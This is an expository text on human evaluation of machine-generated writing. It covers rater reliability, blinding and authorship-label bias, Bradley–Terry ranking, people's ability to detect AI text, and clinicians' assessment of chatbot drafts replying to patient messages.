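The three teachers were qualified to teach English to speakers of other languages and had long experience marking student writing. They rated the 200 human stories first and GPT-2's 200 stories a week later. Nobody told them that a machine had written the second set. They clearly preferred the human stories on everything but grammar, as the last rows of the table show.

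The three teachers also found GPT-2's stories harder to rate. Their average time per story rose from 70 seconds for the human stories to 87 for GPT-2's, while the workers' average time fell. All three said coherence was the hardest quality to judge in GPT-2's stories, although it had been easy to judge in the human ones. They kept trying to work out the meaning of strange turns that often had none.

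The teachers may have done better for reasons other than expertise. The same three teachers rated both the human stories and GPT-2's, whereas different workers rated each set when the sets were shown separately. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, but most workers rated only one or two. Careful lay readers who each rated all 400 stories might have done nearly as well, but the researchers did not test this.

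The teachers didn't agree much about individual stories either. Their alpha for coherence was 0.14 on the human stories and 0.17 on GPT-2's, about the same as the workers' on the days they agreed more. Each average covers 600 ratings, so much of this noise cancels out, and the averages can clearly distinguish two sources even when a single story's score is unreliable. This averaging doesn't help a person choosing which of two stories to publish.

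Three other certified teachers, recruited on the freelance site Upwork, also rated the human stories higher on everything but grammar, and they agreed with one another more than the first three did. The teachers did not cost much more than the Mechanical Turk workers. Rating 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with the first teachers and $262.50 with the Upwork teachers.

Experts are the better choice for finding faults. They are a doubtful substitute for ordinary readers when the question is what ordinary readers enjoy.

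### Three raters are a small sample too

The variance formula given earlier, s_T²/k + s_E²/(km), assumes that every text has its own m raters. In practice the same few people often rate everything, and on Mechanical Turk a handful of prolific workers can account for more than half of the stories. Part of each rater's difference from other people is then a habit of strictness that follows the rater from one text to the next. If R raters each score all k texts, and strictness has standard deviation s_R, the variance of the average score becomes

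s_T²/k + s_R²/R + (s_E² − s_R²)/(kR).

The middle term does not shrink as the evaluator adds texts. The papers that Mei and colleagues examined typically used 170 texts and three raters. With those numbers, s_T = 0.5 and s_E = 1 as before, and s_R = 0.5, the standard error is 0.29. Without the middle term it would be 0.05, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having drawn these three raters rather than others. Doubling the number of texts would hardly change the standard error, but using twelve raters would reduce it to about 0.15.

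If the same raters score two models, their strictness shifts both averages equally and doesn't affect the difference. This is probably one reason the teachers could tell the two sources apart and the separate groups of workers could not. But it holds only if raters keep the same standard throughout. The teachers reported that they had to readjust their scale when they reached GPT-2's stories, because these were so much worse, and any extra leniency will have narrowed the gap. Mixing the two sets in random order would have prevented this.

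### Lapses, standards and taste

Evaluators usually treat disagreement as error and try to average it out. To find out where it came from, Karpinska and colleagues had two of the teachers discuss sixty of the cases on which the pair had disagreed most. The researchers left out likability, which they considered too subjective.

The teachers first rated the stories again without seeing their earlier scores. In about a fifth of the cases, one of them contradicted their own earlier rating, which was a lapse. Some disagreements arose because a story assumed knowledge that one teacher lacked. Others came from slang that broke the rules of grammar but suited the prompt, so one teacher scored it high and the other low. After discussion, they agreed on 80% of the stories still in dispute and differed on the rest only because one of them was stricter.

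More careful reading would prevent the lapses. The trouble over slang came from a gap in the instructions, and one sentence on how to treat dialogue and dialect would have settled it. The teachers asked for a standard marking guide. A rater's strictness does little harm if every rater rates every text.

Two equally careful readers can like different stories without either being wrong. Alpha for likability was close to zero in every group, including teachers. The evaluator should show the spread of likability scores, because a story that half its readers score 5 and the other half score 1 has the same average as one that everyone scores 3. Having the same people rate the stories again helps separate taste from carelessness, since a careless rater's scores will change and a preference should mostly stay the same.

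Raters can be plainly wrong about contradictions. Miriam's landlord either broke his promise or didn't, and a rater who calls the letter consistent has missed something. The usual ways of combining raters' answers work badly for contradictions. Mei and colleagues found that, of the papers that reported how they resolved disagreements, 38% used a majority vote, 24% averaged the answers, and 17% had raters reach a consensus.

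Suppose each of three raters has a 30% chance of noticing a contradiction, independently of the others. At least two of them will notice it only 22% of the time, so a majority vote, which discards anything only one rater notices, is less sensitive than a single reader. At least one will notice it 66% of the time. To judge global coherence, the evaluator should therefore collect every passage that any rater flags and have somebody check each one against the text to weed out false alarms.

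### What the papers leave out

Mei and colleagues studied how much researchers report about their human evaluations. They started with 9,172 papers from the main language-processing conferences between 2023 and 2025, and hand-coded 284 from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated free-form generated text. They checked each paper for twenty items that another team would need to understand or repeat the study, such as the instructions, the number of raters, how the researchers found them, and how far the raters agreed.

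The median paper reported seven of the twenty items. No paper reported all of them, and only five reported more than thirteen. Some items do not apply to every study, so the researchers would have expected about fifteen or sixteen. They gave credit for even a brief mention of an item.

Of the papers, 98% named the qualities they measured, but only about half included guidelines for the raters or a reason for choosing those qualities. Among papers that gave these numbers, the median was 170 rated samples and three raters, and the number of samples ranged from 10 to 23,040. None of the 284 papers used a power analysis to decide how many samples it needed, and 9% reported statistical measures such as confidence. Only 46% gave any figure for agreement between raters. Just 6% described steps to filter out bad data, such as attention checks, though the Mechanical Turk results show that filtering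 can change the outcome.

Not all of these studies concern long text in the sense used here. The largest group was about dialogue, and only thirteen papers were about generating stories. Researchers who left out an item may still have been careful, since they may have trained their raters well and cut the description to save space. But readers then can't tell a good study from a poor one.

Human evaluation is also becoming less common in research on free-form generation. By the researchers' automatic count, the share of papers on the topic that included it fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025 at the conferences they covered.

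### Repeating a fluency study

The most direct way to test a rating study is to have other people repeat it. ReproHum, a project involving many laboratories, organizes repeats of human evaluations of language systems. In *ReproHum #0033-3*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) at the University of Groningen repeated a 2022 study of fluency. The texts were short definitions of scientific terms, so the results apply to long text only by analogy, but the rating procedure was ordinary. Two raters scored 300 definitions by three systems on a scale from 1 ("Not at all" fluent) to 4 ("Very").

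| System | Original fluency score | Groningen score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM-Reranker | 3.71 | 3.02 | 0.69 |
| GeDi | 3.20 | 2.40 | 0.80 |
| DExpert | 2.33 | 1.81 | 0.52 |

The systems ranked in the same order, and the differences between them changed by less than 0.3 points, but the scores themselves fell by half a point or more on a scale only three points long. The repetition supported the original paper's finding that the first system was more fluent than the others, but not its description of that system's definitions as close to "Very" fluent. An earlier repetition in the same project also found the same ranking with lower scores. The strictness term predicts this pattern when two new raters replace two old ones, although two raters are too few to rule out other causes.

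Agreement fell too, from an alpha of 0.63 to 0.45. One of the new raters found fluency very ambiguous and took factual accuracy into account. The original raters had no reason to do this, because the study measured accuracy separately. Both new raters marked definitions down for stray punctuation, and nobody knows how the original raters treated it. One of the original raters was an author of the paper, and both had received training that the paper did not describe.

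Li and colleagues in Groningen tried to keep everything the same as in the original study, but the instructions for the fluency task were no longer available, and an email exchange with the original researchers did not recover them. So they wrote new instructions with their own examples of fluent and non-fluent definitions.

Repetitions of this kind are now regular. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) describes the fifth round since 2021. The same research community has developed the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a long questionnaire for recording the details of a study in a standard form, and the Groningen team filled one in before starting. Shimorina and Belz (2022), reporting on its first use in practice, acknowledge that completing it takes substantial work. The current version, introduced in *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and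 Thomson, 2025), has better questions, clearer guidance and a new tool for filling it in.

Mei and colleagues suggest a less demanding minimum, a single paragraph covering most of the essentials, and give one about their own coding as an example. The agreement figures in that example differ from those elsewhere in their paper. The example also refers readers to an appendix for the full instructions and screenshots of the coders' screen, the material that the Groningen team had to reconstruct.

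## Blinded rating and guessing who wrote the text

Blinded rating means rating a text without knowing which system or person wrote it. Raters who know the source tend to judge it along with the text. The English teachers' verdict on GPT-2's stories is more credible because the teachers did not know where the stories came from.

### What a label does to a score

University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an early experiment with ChatGPT in which readers rated a story poorly when told that AI had written it, even if a person had. University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that this bias persisted when researchers tried to reduce it. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, which appears to cover the same research, describes three experiments that presented the story as the work of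 a person using a program as a tool. Readers judged it just as harshly. The researchers tested both machine-written stories and award-winning stories by people.

In these experiments, the researchers decided which label each reader saw. A study that only asks readers who they think wrote a text cannot measure the effect of a label. Readers may dislike a poem because they think a machine wrote it, or they may think a machine wrote it because they dislike it. Either could explain Kyoto University's finding that people gave lower scores to haiku they believed were machine-written.

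In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) compared blinded readers with readers who saw authorship labels. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a French book from 1947 that tells one anecdote about a bus passenger in ninety-nine styles. They chose thirty of the styles, such as "Cockney", "Dream" and "Sonnet", and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the anecdote in each. 556 people each saw five pairs, each with one version by Queneau in English translation and one by GPT-4, and chose the version that better matched the style. One group saw only the letters A and B, another saw true labels, and a third saw the labels reversed. Thirteen language models did the same task.

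| Labels shown | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models' choices of GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Reversed | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The blinded group slightly but significantly preferred GPT-4. A researcher who used only true labels would have missed this and concluded that people found the two writers about equally good at the task. Reversing the true labels shifted people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. In a second experiment, fourteen models judged versions written by all fourteen, and the labels shifted their choices by 25.8 points.

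The human label was "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)", so some of the effect on people may have been respect for a named author. Haverals and Martin repeated the test only with models as judges, using the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and found an effect of similar size. The models' unlabelled condition may not have been fully blind, because Queneau's book is famous and models trained on it could have recognized his versions.

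### How to hide the source

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare stories by two models and a group of human writers. One person draws the stories at random, replaces each author's name with a code and keeps the list of codes. Other people score the stories, and nobody looks at the list until all the scores are in. The person who draws the stories should not score any, because they will remember who wrote them. A developer's own staff are also poor raters, since they may know their model's habits well enough to recognize its stories.

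Next, the evaluator removes clues that have nothing to do with the writing. Chatbots often introduce a text with a remark to the user, and Haverals and Martin deleted phrases such as "Here is the rewritten version:" from GPT-4's output. Bold type, headings, bullet points and the shape of the quotation marks can also reveal the source. The simplest remedy is to convert every text, including the human ones, to the same plain format by the same rule. The evaluator should leave the wording alone, because replacing a model's characteristic words would change what raters are supposed to judge. Formatting is harder to decide on in a long report, because headings help the reader and a plain version may hide a real advantage of one system.

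All the writers should have the same prompts and the same target length. Otherwise raters may compare an easy subject with a hard one, or reward the longer text for seeming more thorough. Asking for 1,000 words is better than cutting every text to that length, because cutting removes endings, as it did to the human stories in the study by Xie and colleagues.

The order of the texts needs to be random too. If raters pick the left-hand text 55% of the time when two texts are equally good, a system that always appears on the left will win 55% of its comparisons against an equally good system. Random placement lowers that to 50%. Haverals and Martin randomized both which side each version appeared on and the order of the five pairs.

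Raters who know that some of the texts come from a machine will probably start looking for them and, in effect, label the texts themselves. The instructions for Haverals and Martin's blinded group did not mention AI. An evaluator can check how well the blinding worked by asking raters, after they have given all their scores, where they think each text came from.

### Turning choices into a ranking

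When raters choose between two texts, the evaluator gets wins and losses instead of scores. A common way to turn them into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system i a positive number π_i, called its strength, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = π_i/(π_i + π_j).

Only the ratios between strengths matter, so the evaluator can set one strength to 1. A system with strength 3 beats a system with strength 1 three times out of four.

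Suppose systems A, B and C each write a story for the same 100 prompts, and a different rater judges each pair of stories. A beats B 60 times, A beats C 75 times, and B beats C 70 times. The evaluator looks for the strengths that make these results most probable. In this model, those strengths make each system's expected number of wins equal its actual number, which is 135 for A, 110 for B and 55 for C. If C's strength is set to 1, A's is about 3.18 and B's is about 2.22.

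| Comparison | Wins observed | Wins expected from the strengths |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60 | 59 |
| A over C | 75 | 76 |
| B over C | 70 | 69 |

The model can also predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. If the evaluator had never compared A with C, the model could multiply the odds for A over B (60 to 40, or 1.5) by the odds for B over C (70 to 30, or 2.33). The result is 3.5, which means A should beat C 78% of the time. Evaluators with many systems can therefore skip a large share of the possible pairs, which saves a lot of reading when the stories are long.

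The prediction assumes that a single strength describes each system. This assumption fails if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 40, perhaps because readers notice the plot in one pairing and the prose in another. Every system then has 100 wins, so all three strengths are equal and the model predicts 50 wins for each side in every pair. Comparing the observed wins with the expected ones, as in the table, will reveal the mismatch.

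The same arithmetic can separate the appeal of a text from the appeal of its label. Let q be the odds that a reader chooses GPT-4's version when there are no labels, and suppose the human label multiplies a version's odds by c. The odds for GPT-4's version are then q/c under true labels and qc under reversed labels. For people, Haverals and Martin's results give odds of 0.92 and 1.60. The product of these odds is q², so q = 1.21, and readers without labels should choose GPT-4's version 54.7% of the time. The blinded group chose it 55.3% of the time, so the assumption fits well. The ratio of the reversed-label odds to the true-label odds is c², which gives c = 1.32 for people and 2.05 for models.

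### Six stories with true and false labels

In August 2026, newspapers in several countries reported that readers rated AI-written stories above human ones. The study, *Bot or not*, was by Sears and Weisberg (2026), psychologists at Villanova University. Their first experiment had 1,498 participants according to the preprint and 1,682 according to the published version. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that each participant read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three that ChatGPT wrote on comparable themes.

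Sears and Weisberg told half of the readers that a human had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had. Both the human stories and ChatGPT's stories appeared under each label, so the label was false for some readers. Readers rated the story's quality and how absorbing it was. According to the Beijing News, the researchers asked about attention, emotional involvement and mental imagery, among other things.

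Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. Scores rose a further 3% when readers believed the author was human. ChatGPT's stories labelled as human-written received the highest ratings, according to the publisher's statement quoted in The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

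To see how the two effects combine, we can set the average quality rating of human-written stories labeled as ChatGPT's to 100 and assume a human label adds three points to either kind of story.

| | Readers told "human" | Readers told "ChatGPT" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's stories | 109 | 106 |
| Human stories | 103 | 100 |

If every label had been true, the comparison would have been between 106 and 103, and ChatGPT's advantage would have been half as large. Every story in this experiment had a label, so the study was not blinded in the usual sense. Crossing the kind of story with the label has much the same effect, because each kind of story carries each label equally often.

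The experiment provides much stronger evidence for the effect of the label than for a general difference between ChatGPT and human authors. The label's effect was measured on the same six stories with only the label changed, so differences in quality between the stories cancel out, and well over a thousand readers are enough to measure it. The comparison between ChatGPT and human authors rests on three stories from each. About 280 people read each story, but the variance formula given earlier, with the same values, gives a standard error of 0.29 points for each source's average. Treating all the ratings as independent would give only 0.03. Even if neither source were better in general, ChatGPT's story would do better in all three pairs one time in eight. The study shows that readers liked these three ChatGPT stories more than these three human ones, but it is weak evidence about ChatGPT's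 stories as a whole and even weaker evidence about fiction longer than a short story.

In two further experiments, 905 other people read both kinds of story and guessed where each came from. Sears and Weisberg report that they did no better than chance. According to Il Foglio, they were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. If about half the participants took part in each, and guessing would give 50%, then 39% is too low to be chance. That would mean readers noticed a real difference between the texts but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They may have expected a machine to write worse than it did, or one of the human stories may have seemed unusually mechanical. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not.

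### Three questions that get mixed up

In an identification test, readers guess whether a human or a machine wrote a text. In a preference test, they choose which text they like more. Neither test has readers rate coherence, though people often treat success in either as a sign of good writing in general.

The landlord's letter to Miriam would probably do well in an identification test. It has goats, a chapel roof and a gruff promise, and the wrong name for the builder looks like a mistake a busy man might make. Many readers would like it. It is also incoherent, because it raises the rent that it has promised not to raise. Here is a second invented letter on the same subjects:

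> Dear Miriam,
>
> I hope this letter finds you well. I am writing to address the three matters raised in your letter of 9 May: the roof, the rent and the garden wall. Tom Hale will repair the roof in July. Your rent will remain unchanged until this work is complete. The council will rebuild the wall this summer.
>
> Please do not hesitate to contact me should you require any further clarification.
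>
> Yours sincerely,
> Edwin Marsh

Many readers would guess that a machine wrote this, and few would choose it over the letter with the goats. But it contains no contradictions, and Miriam can rely on its information about her rent.

How accurately readers identify a text's source also doesn't always match how strongly they prefer one source over another. The writer Ben Mauk took a *New York Times* quiz that paired human and machine-written passages, and picked the human one four times out of five. He did not think any of the paragraphs were particularly good, and he concluded that his score revealed nothing meaningful about what he likes to read. The readers in *Bot or not* could not identify the source reliably but rated one source's stories higher. Köbis and Mossink's study of poems showed that hand-picking a machine's texts can make them much harder to identify while changing readers'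 preferences only a little.

A machine can pass an identification test by writing badly if the human texts are bad in similar ways. People make spelling mistakes, lose track of their point and contradict themselves, so these flaws don't make it obvious that a machine wrote a text.

### From coin-flipping to one mistake in 300

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could tell human-written text from machine-generated text. They collected 50 stories, 50 local news articles and 50 recipes written by people, and had GPT-2 and GPT-3 each generate 50 more of each kind. They cut each text after the sentence that took it past 100 words. On Mechanical Turk, 780 people each rated five texts on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated".

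Readers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3. The drop was largest for stories, from 62% to 48%. Readers also tended to answer "human", which overall accuracy doesn't show. The published figures imply that they called about 56% of GPT-2's stories machine-made, and about 32% of the human stories they saw with them. With GPT-3, they called about 36% of the machine's stories and about 40% of the human ones machine-made, so the true source made almost no difference to their answers. They were about as confident with GPT-3 as with GPT-2.

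Clark and colleagues also asked readers for their reasons, and analyzed 150 of the replies about GPT-3. Remarks about form, such as spelling, grammar and style, were nearly twice as common as remarks about content. Readers disagreed about whether spelling mistakes suggested a human or a machine. One expressed the already outdated view that "usually AI has terrible grammer".

The researchers then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new people. One group read instructions that told them to look for repetition and factual errors and not to rely on grammar. Another practiced on three texts and saw the right answer and an explanation after each. The third practiced on pairs, one human text and one machine text from the same prompt. Accuracy rose to 55% at most, and only the practice with single texts improved it significantly overall.

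Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2020), in *RoFT*, built a website where readers see a passage that begins with human writing and mark the point where it switches to a model's. In a passage of ten sentences, a reader marking one at random would be exactly right about one time in ten, so the task can separate good readers from lucky ones faster than a yes-or-no question can. It also rewards attention to how each sentence fits what came before, so it is closer to a test of coherence.

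*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) drew on more than 21,000 reader judgments and found that readers often struggled but differed greatly in skill, and that they could improve over time when they had an incentive. Overall, they did significantly better than chance, according to Penn Engineering's article of the same title. The models rarely made grammatical mistakes, but they made errors of common sense, relevance and logic that people could learn to spot. Dugan warned in the article that these errors would keep changing as models improved.

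Some readers can still identify text from more recent models. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to read 300 non-fiction articles, label each as human or machine-written, and explain each decision in a paragraph. The machine-written articles came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro. The majority vote of five readers who often used chatbots for writing was wrong about only one article. It outperformed most of the detection software tested, even on texts that had been paraphrased or "humanized" to disguise their source. The readers relied heavily on particular words, but also noticed more complex features that software has difficulty assessing.

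A majority vote is more accurate than the individual readers, but voting can explain only a small part of the difference from Clark and colleagues' results. If five readers are each right 55% of the time, independently, their majority is right 59% of the time. For the majority to be wrong only once in 300 times, each reader would have to be right about 93% of the time.

Experience with chatbots is a more convincing explanation. In 2021 few people had read much machine-written text, and three practice examples are a poor substitute for months of daily use. *Bot or not* supports this explanation, since it found that familiarity with AI helped and familiarity with fiction did not. Ordinary readers still do badly. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell human writing from that of any of six models.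 Participants made only about two judgments each, so they had little opportunity to learn.

The models also changed in a way that may have helped experienced readers. GPT-3 was built to continue whatever text it received, so its output took on the style of the examples in its prompt. Developers have trained later chatbots to give helpful, polished answers, which leaves them with recurring habits that regular users learn to recognize. The length of the sample also matters, because a habit that appears once every 300 words will often be missing from a 100-word excerpt but will usually appear several times in a whole article. No single study varied all these factors, so their relative importance is unclear.

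The skill of Russell and colleagues' readers is a problem for blinded rating, because removing the labels does not blind a rater who can recognize a chatbot from its vocabulary. People who use these tools every day may therefore bring back the bias that blinding was meant to remove, and the usual recruits for a rating study, such as students and staff in language-technology laboratories, are likely to be daily users. Asking raters to guess who wrote the texts after they finish scoring at least shows how many could tell.

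### Experts, ordinary readers and imitations of famous authors

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) compared readers with different training. Expert human writers and AI models each wrote passages in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Junot Díaz. The passages were at most 450 words, according to Mauk. Readers saw a human passage and a machine passage and chose which was closer to the author's style and which was better written. Twenty-eight readers trained in a master's program in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers made 10,920 judgments in total.

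When the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, with odds ratios of 0.16 for style and 0.13 for quality (1 means no preference, and lower values favor the human writers). The ordinary readers had no clear preference on style (1.06) and preferred the machine's passages for quality (1.82). Mauk writes that both groups strongly preferred the human writers at this stage, but the paper's figures support this only for the trained readers.

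The odds ratios make the preferences look larger than they were. If 1.82 were ordinary odds, the college-educated readers would have chosen the machine's passage 65% of the time, but they chose it in only 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. The ratio probably divides a machine passage's odds of winning by a human passage's, which squares the odds. If so, the trained readers chose the machine's passage for quality about 27% of the time. They still clearly preferred the human writers, but by much less than the "six- to eight-fold" preference described in the paper suggests.

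The trained readers also agreed with one another more. On quality, their agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, a statistic similar to alpha, was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the larger group of other readers. The larger group's average preference is therefore a poor guide to what any one of its members would choose.

The researchers then fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on the complete works of each author it was to imitate. Mauk reports that both groups now preferred the machine's passages. The extra training and the writing cost a median of $81 per author. Fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' earlier verdict, which therefore applied to models working from a prompt, not to machine writing in general.

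Mauk objects to calling any of this a comparison of literary works, because people don't buy single paragraphs. He suspects that readers value clarity and simple rhetorical devices more in a standalone paragraph than in one from a longer work. A 450-word passage may be enough to judge an author's style, but not to show that readers would prefer a fine-tuned model's novel. These passages also don't test Mauk's suspicion that models can't tell a long story without a person guiding them. Systems like Wan and Chen's now write 100,000-word stories, though with some contradictions.

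### What raters can't see when the labels are gone

Blinding hides who wrote each text, but it doesn't correct for how the texts were chosen. Comparing a cherry-picked machine story with a randomly drawn human one is unfair even when the raters are blinded. A blinded study can also use far too few texts. In *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) gave twenty readers two stories by ChatGPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia without saying who wrote them. The machine's stories received slightly higher average ratings, but the study included only one human-written story, and a different one by Moravia could easily have changed the result.

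Blinding also doesn't help raters judge what an excerpt leaves out. Clark and colleagues used passages of about 100 words, Mark Lawrence about 350, and Chakrabarty and colleagues at most 450, so even unanimous praise from their readers would be almost no evidence of global coherence in long texts.

Ease of reading can also bias ratings, though less obviously. According to the Beijing News, the *Bot or not* researchers suggest that ChatGPT's stories did well because they were clearer, more direct and explicit about their themes, while the human stories left more for readers to infer. Cameron Jones, a psychologist not involved in the study, said that models learn to be an average, inoffensive sort of person who can appeal to almost everyone, Il Foglio reports. A paid participant who reads a story once on a screen and rates it immediately has little reason to reward one that needs a second reading.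 The trained readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study may have preferred the human passages partly because they were used to reading work that takes more effort.

An evaluator could test this explanation by having an editor rewrite each human story to state its theme openly and use simpler sentences, then adding the rewritten versions to the blinded comparison. If they do as well as the machine's stories, the machine's advantage was probably ease of reading. The evaluator could also ask the same readers a week later which stories they remember, since they may forget a story that was easy to read.

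Whether ease of reading should count depends on the text. It is a clear advantage in a letter about rent, as long as the terms are right, but in a story it can mean losing subtlety that some readers value.

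## How generated letters and messages are evaluated

Unlike a story, which can be read on its own, a letter goes to someone who already knows something about its subject and who often wrote first. A good reply answers what that person asked, fits the facts both sides know, agrees with earlier letters and promises only what the sender can deliver. The love letters generated by Strachey's computer did not have to meet these standards, because they were not replies to anyone.

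A single letter is in effect an excerpt from a correspondence. If a reply contradicts a message from three weeks earlier, the correspondence lacks global coherence, but a rater who sees only the reply can't detect the contradiction. *Using large language model to guide patients* cites a review of five million messages from patients in which about 30% of threads had at least three messages.

### A polite reply that ignores the thread

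In this invented example, Mr Osei, a housing association tenant, reports a broken boiler on 3 March and mentions that he works nights and sleeps until two. A repairs officer answers that an engineer will come on the afternoon of 9 March, and that two electric heaters will arrive before then. On 10 March Mr Osei writes again. Nobody came, the heaters never arrived, and he has bought one himself for £40. He asks when the engineer is coming and whether the association will pay him back. A model drafts this answer:

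> Dear Mr Osei,
>
> Thank you for getting in touch. I am so sorry to hear that your boiler is not working, and I know how miserable that is in cold weather.
>
> I have arranged for an engineer to visit you on Thursday 12 March between 9 and 11 in the morning. He will finish the repair that day, so you will have heating and hot water again by the evening.
>
> In the meantime, please let me know if you would like to borrow an electric heater.
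>
> Kind regards,
> Repairs Team

A rater who saw only this letter would probably score it highly for fluency, coherence and warmth. A rater who read the whole thread would see that the letter treats a missed appointment as a new fault, sends the engineer while Mr Osei is asleep, offers a heater that the association has already promised, and doesn't mention the £40. Someone has to check the engineer's diary to confirm the visit, because the thread doesn't show whether it is there. Nobody can yet know whether the engineer will finish in a day, because he may need a part.

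Studies of generated replies often leave out this wider context. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* used single messages and acknowledges that some can't be answered accurately without the patient's medical history or current medications.

### Doctors on a forum

Much of the research on generated replies concerns patients' messages to their doctors. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, drew 195 questions at random from a Reddit forum where volunteer doctors answer the public. They put each question to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) in a fresh session. For each question, three of five health professionals compared the doctor's answer with ChatGPT's. The answers appeared in random order, without phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence".

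The raters preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of the 585 comparisons. On five-point scales, they gave ChatGPT an average of 4.13 for quality and 3.65 for empathy, compared with 3.26 and 2.15 for the doctors. The published 95% interval for the preference, 75.0% to 81.8%, appears to treat all the comparisons as independent. Even if the three raters for each question had always agreed, leaving only 195 independent results, the interval would be about 73% to 84%. Chance in the choice of questions therefore can't explain the preference. The raters are a bigger concern, because there were only five and all were coauthors of the paper.

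ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' averaged 52. To check whether length explained the result, Ayers and colleagues looked at the longest quarter of the doctors' answers and found that raters still preferred ChatGPT's 62% of the time. But that quarter started at about 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's answers had at least 168, so they couldn't compare answers of similar length this way. In *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (2023), Nov, Singh and Mann avoided this problem by asking ChatGPT to match the length of the human reply. However, they measured whether participants could identify the source and how much participants trusted chatbots, not which reply was better.

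Evaluators don't always prefer longer answers. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians did better than ChatGPT on real questions about medication, although their median answer had 77 words and ChatGPT's had 186. The three evaluators were supposed to be blinded, but they recognized ChatGPT's answers between 98.6% and 100% of the time, so some of the physicians' advantage may have come from a bias against machines.

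The forum also made it easy for a chatbot to outperform the doctors, who were volunteers typing a few lines to strangers. A patient's own doctor has the records and may have known the patient for years. Newer models do very well in the same setting. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors rated Gemini 2.5 Pro favorably more than 90% of the time on nine of ten criteria, while at least 45% of their ratings of the Reddit doctors were unfavorable on nine of the ten. This is strong evidence about forum replies, but it is little evidence about replies to a doctor's own patients.

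Ayers and colleagues did not have raters check accuracy separately, and one of their examples shows why an overall preference is hard to interpret. Someone had hit their head on a metal bar while running. The doctor listed a few danger signs and told them to rush to an emergency room if any appeared. The three raters gave the doctor's reply a higher average score for quality than ChatGPT's (4.67 against 4.33), but all of them preferred ChatGPT's, which scored twice as high for empathy.

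*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large group of online participants, who also preferred the chatbot. They found replies more empathic when they believed a physician had written them, regardless of who actually had. They gave the highest empathy ratings to chatbot replies that the researchers had attributed to a physician.

### What doctors do with a draft

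Hospitals mostly use models to draft replies that a doctor then edits and sends. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) simulated this in Boston with GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. GPT-4 generated 100 fictional cancer patients, each with a question, and an oncologist corrected the cases to make them realistic. Six other oncologists handled 26 cases each, first answering questions in their own words, then editing GPT-4's drafts until they were fit to send.

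In 11 of the 156 assessments (7.1%), the oncologist thought the draft carried a risk of severe harm, and in one (0.6%) a risk of death. Most of the dangerous drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the study, reports that 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing.

The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited replies 160. The edited replies covered mostly the same content as the drafts, and doctors agreed with one another far more about clinical content when editing (a kappa of 0.52) than when writing alone (0.10). Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors were adopting the model's judgment, not just its wording. The drafts may also have reminded them of useful advice they would normally leave out to save time. But GPT-4's drafts included advice to come in less often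 than the doctors' own replies did, so doctors who adopt the model's judgment may miss urgent cases.

Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch mistakes. They gave twenty primary care physicians 18 drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and for each error, 13 to 15 of the twenty failed to deal with it adequately, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe to use, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

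A draft may be sent unedited because it was good or because nobody read it carefully. In real clinics, though, doctors and nurses ignore most drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including several pilots in working hospitals. Staff used 12% of the drafts in one pilot, 20% in another and 17.5% in a third, where they sent only 2.6% with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found a similar rate, 19.4%, in the logs of 75 health professionals in New York. The system there drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read.

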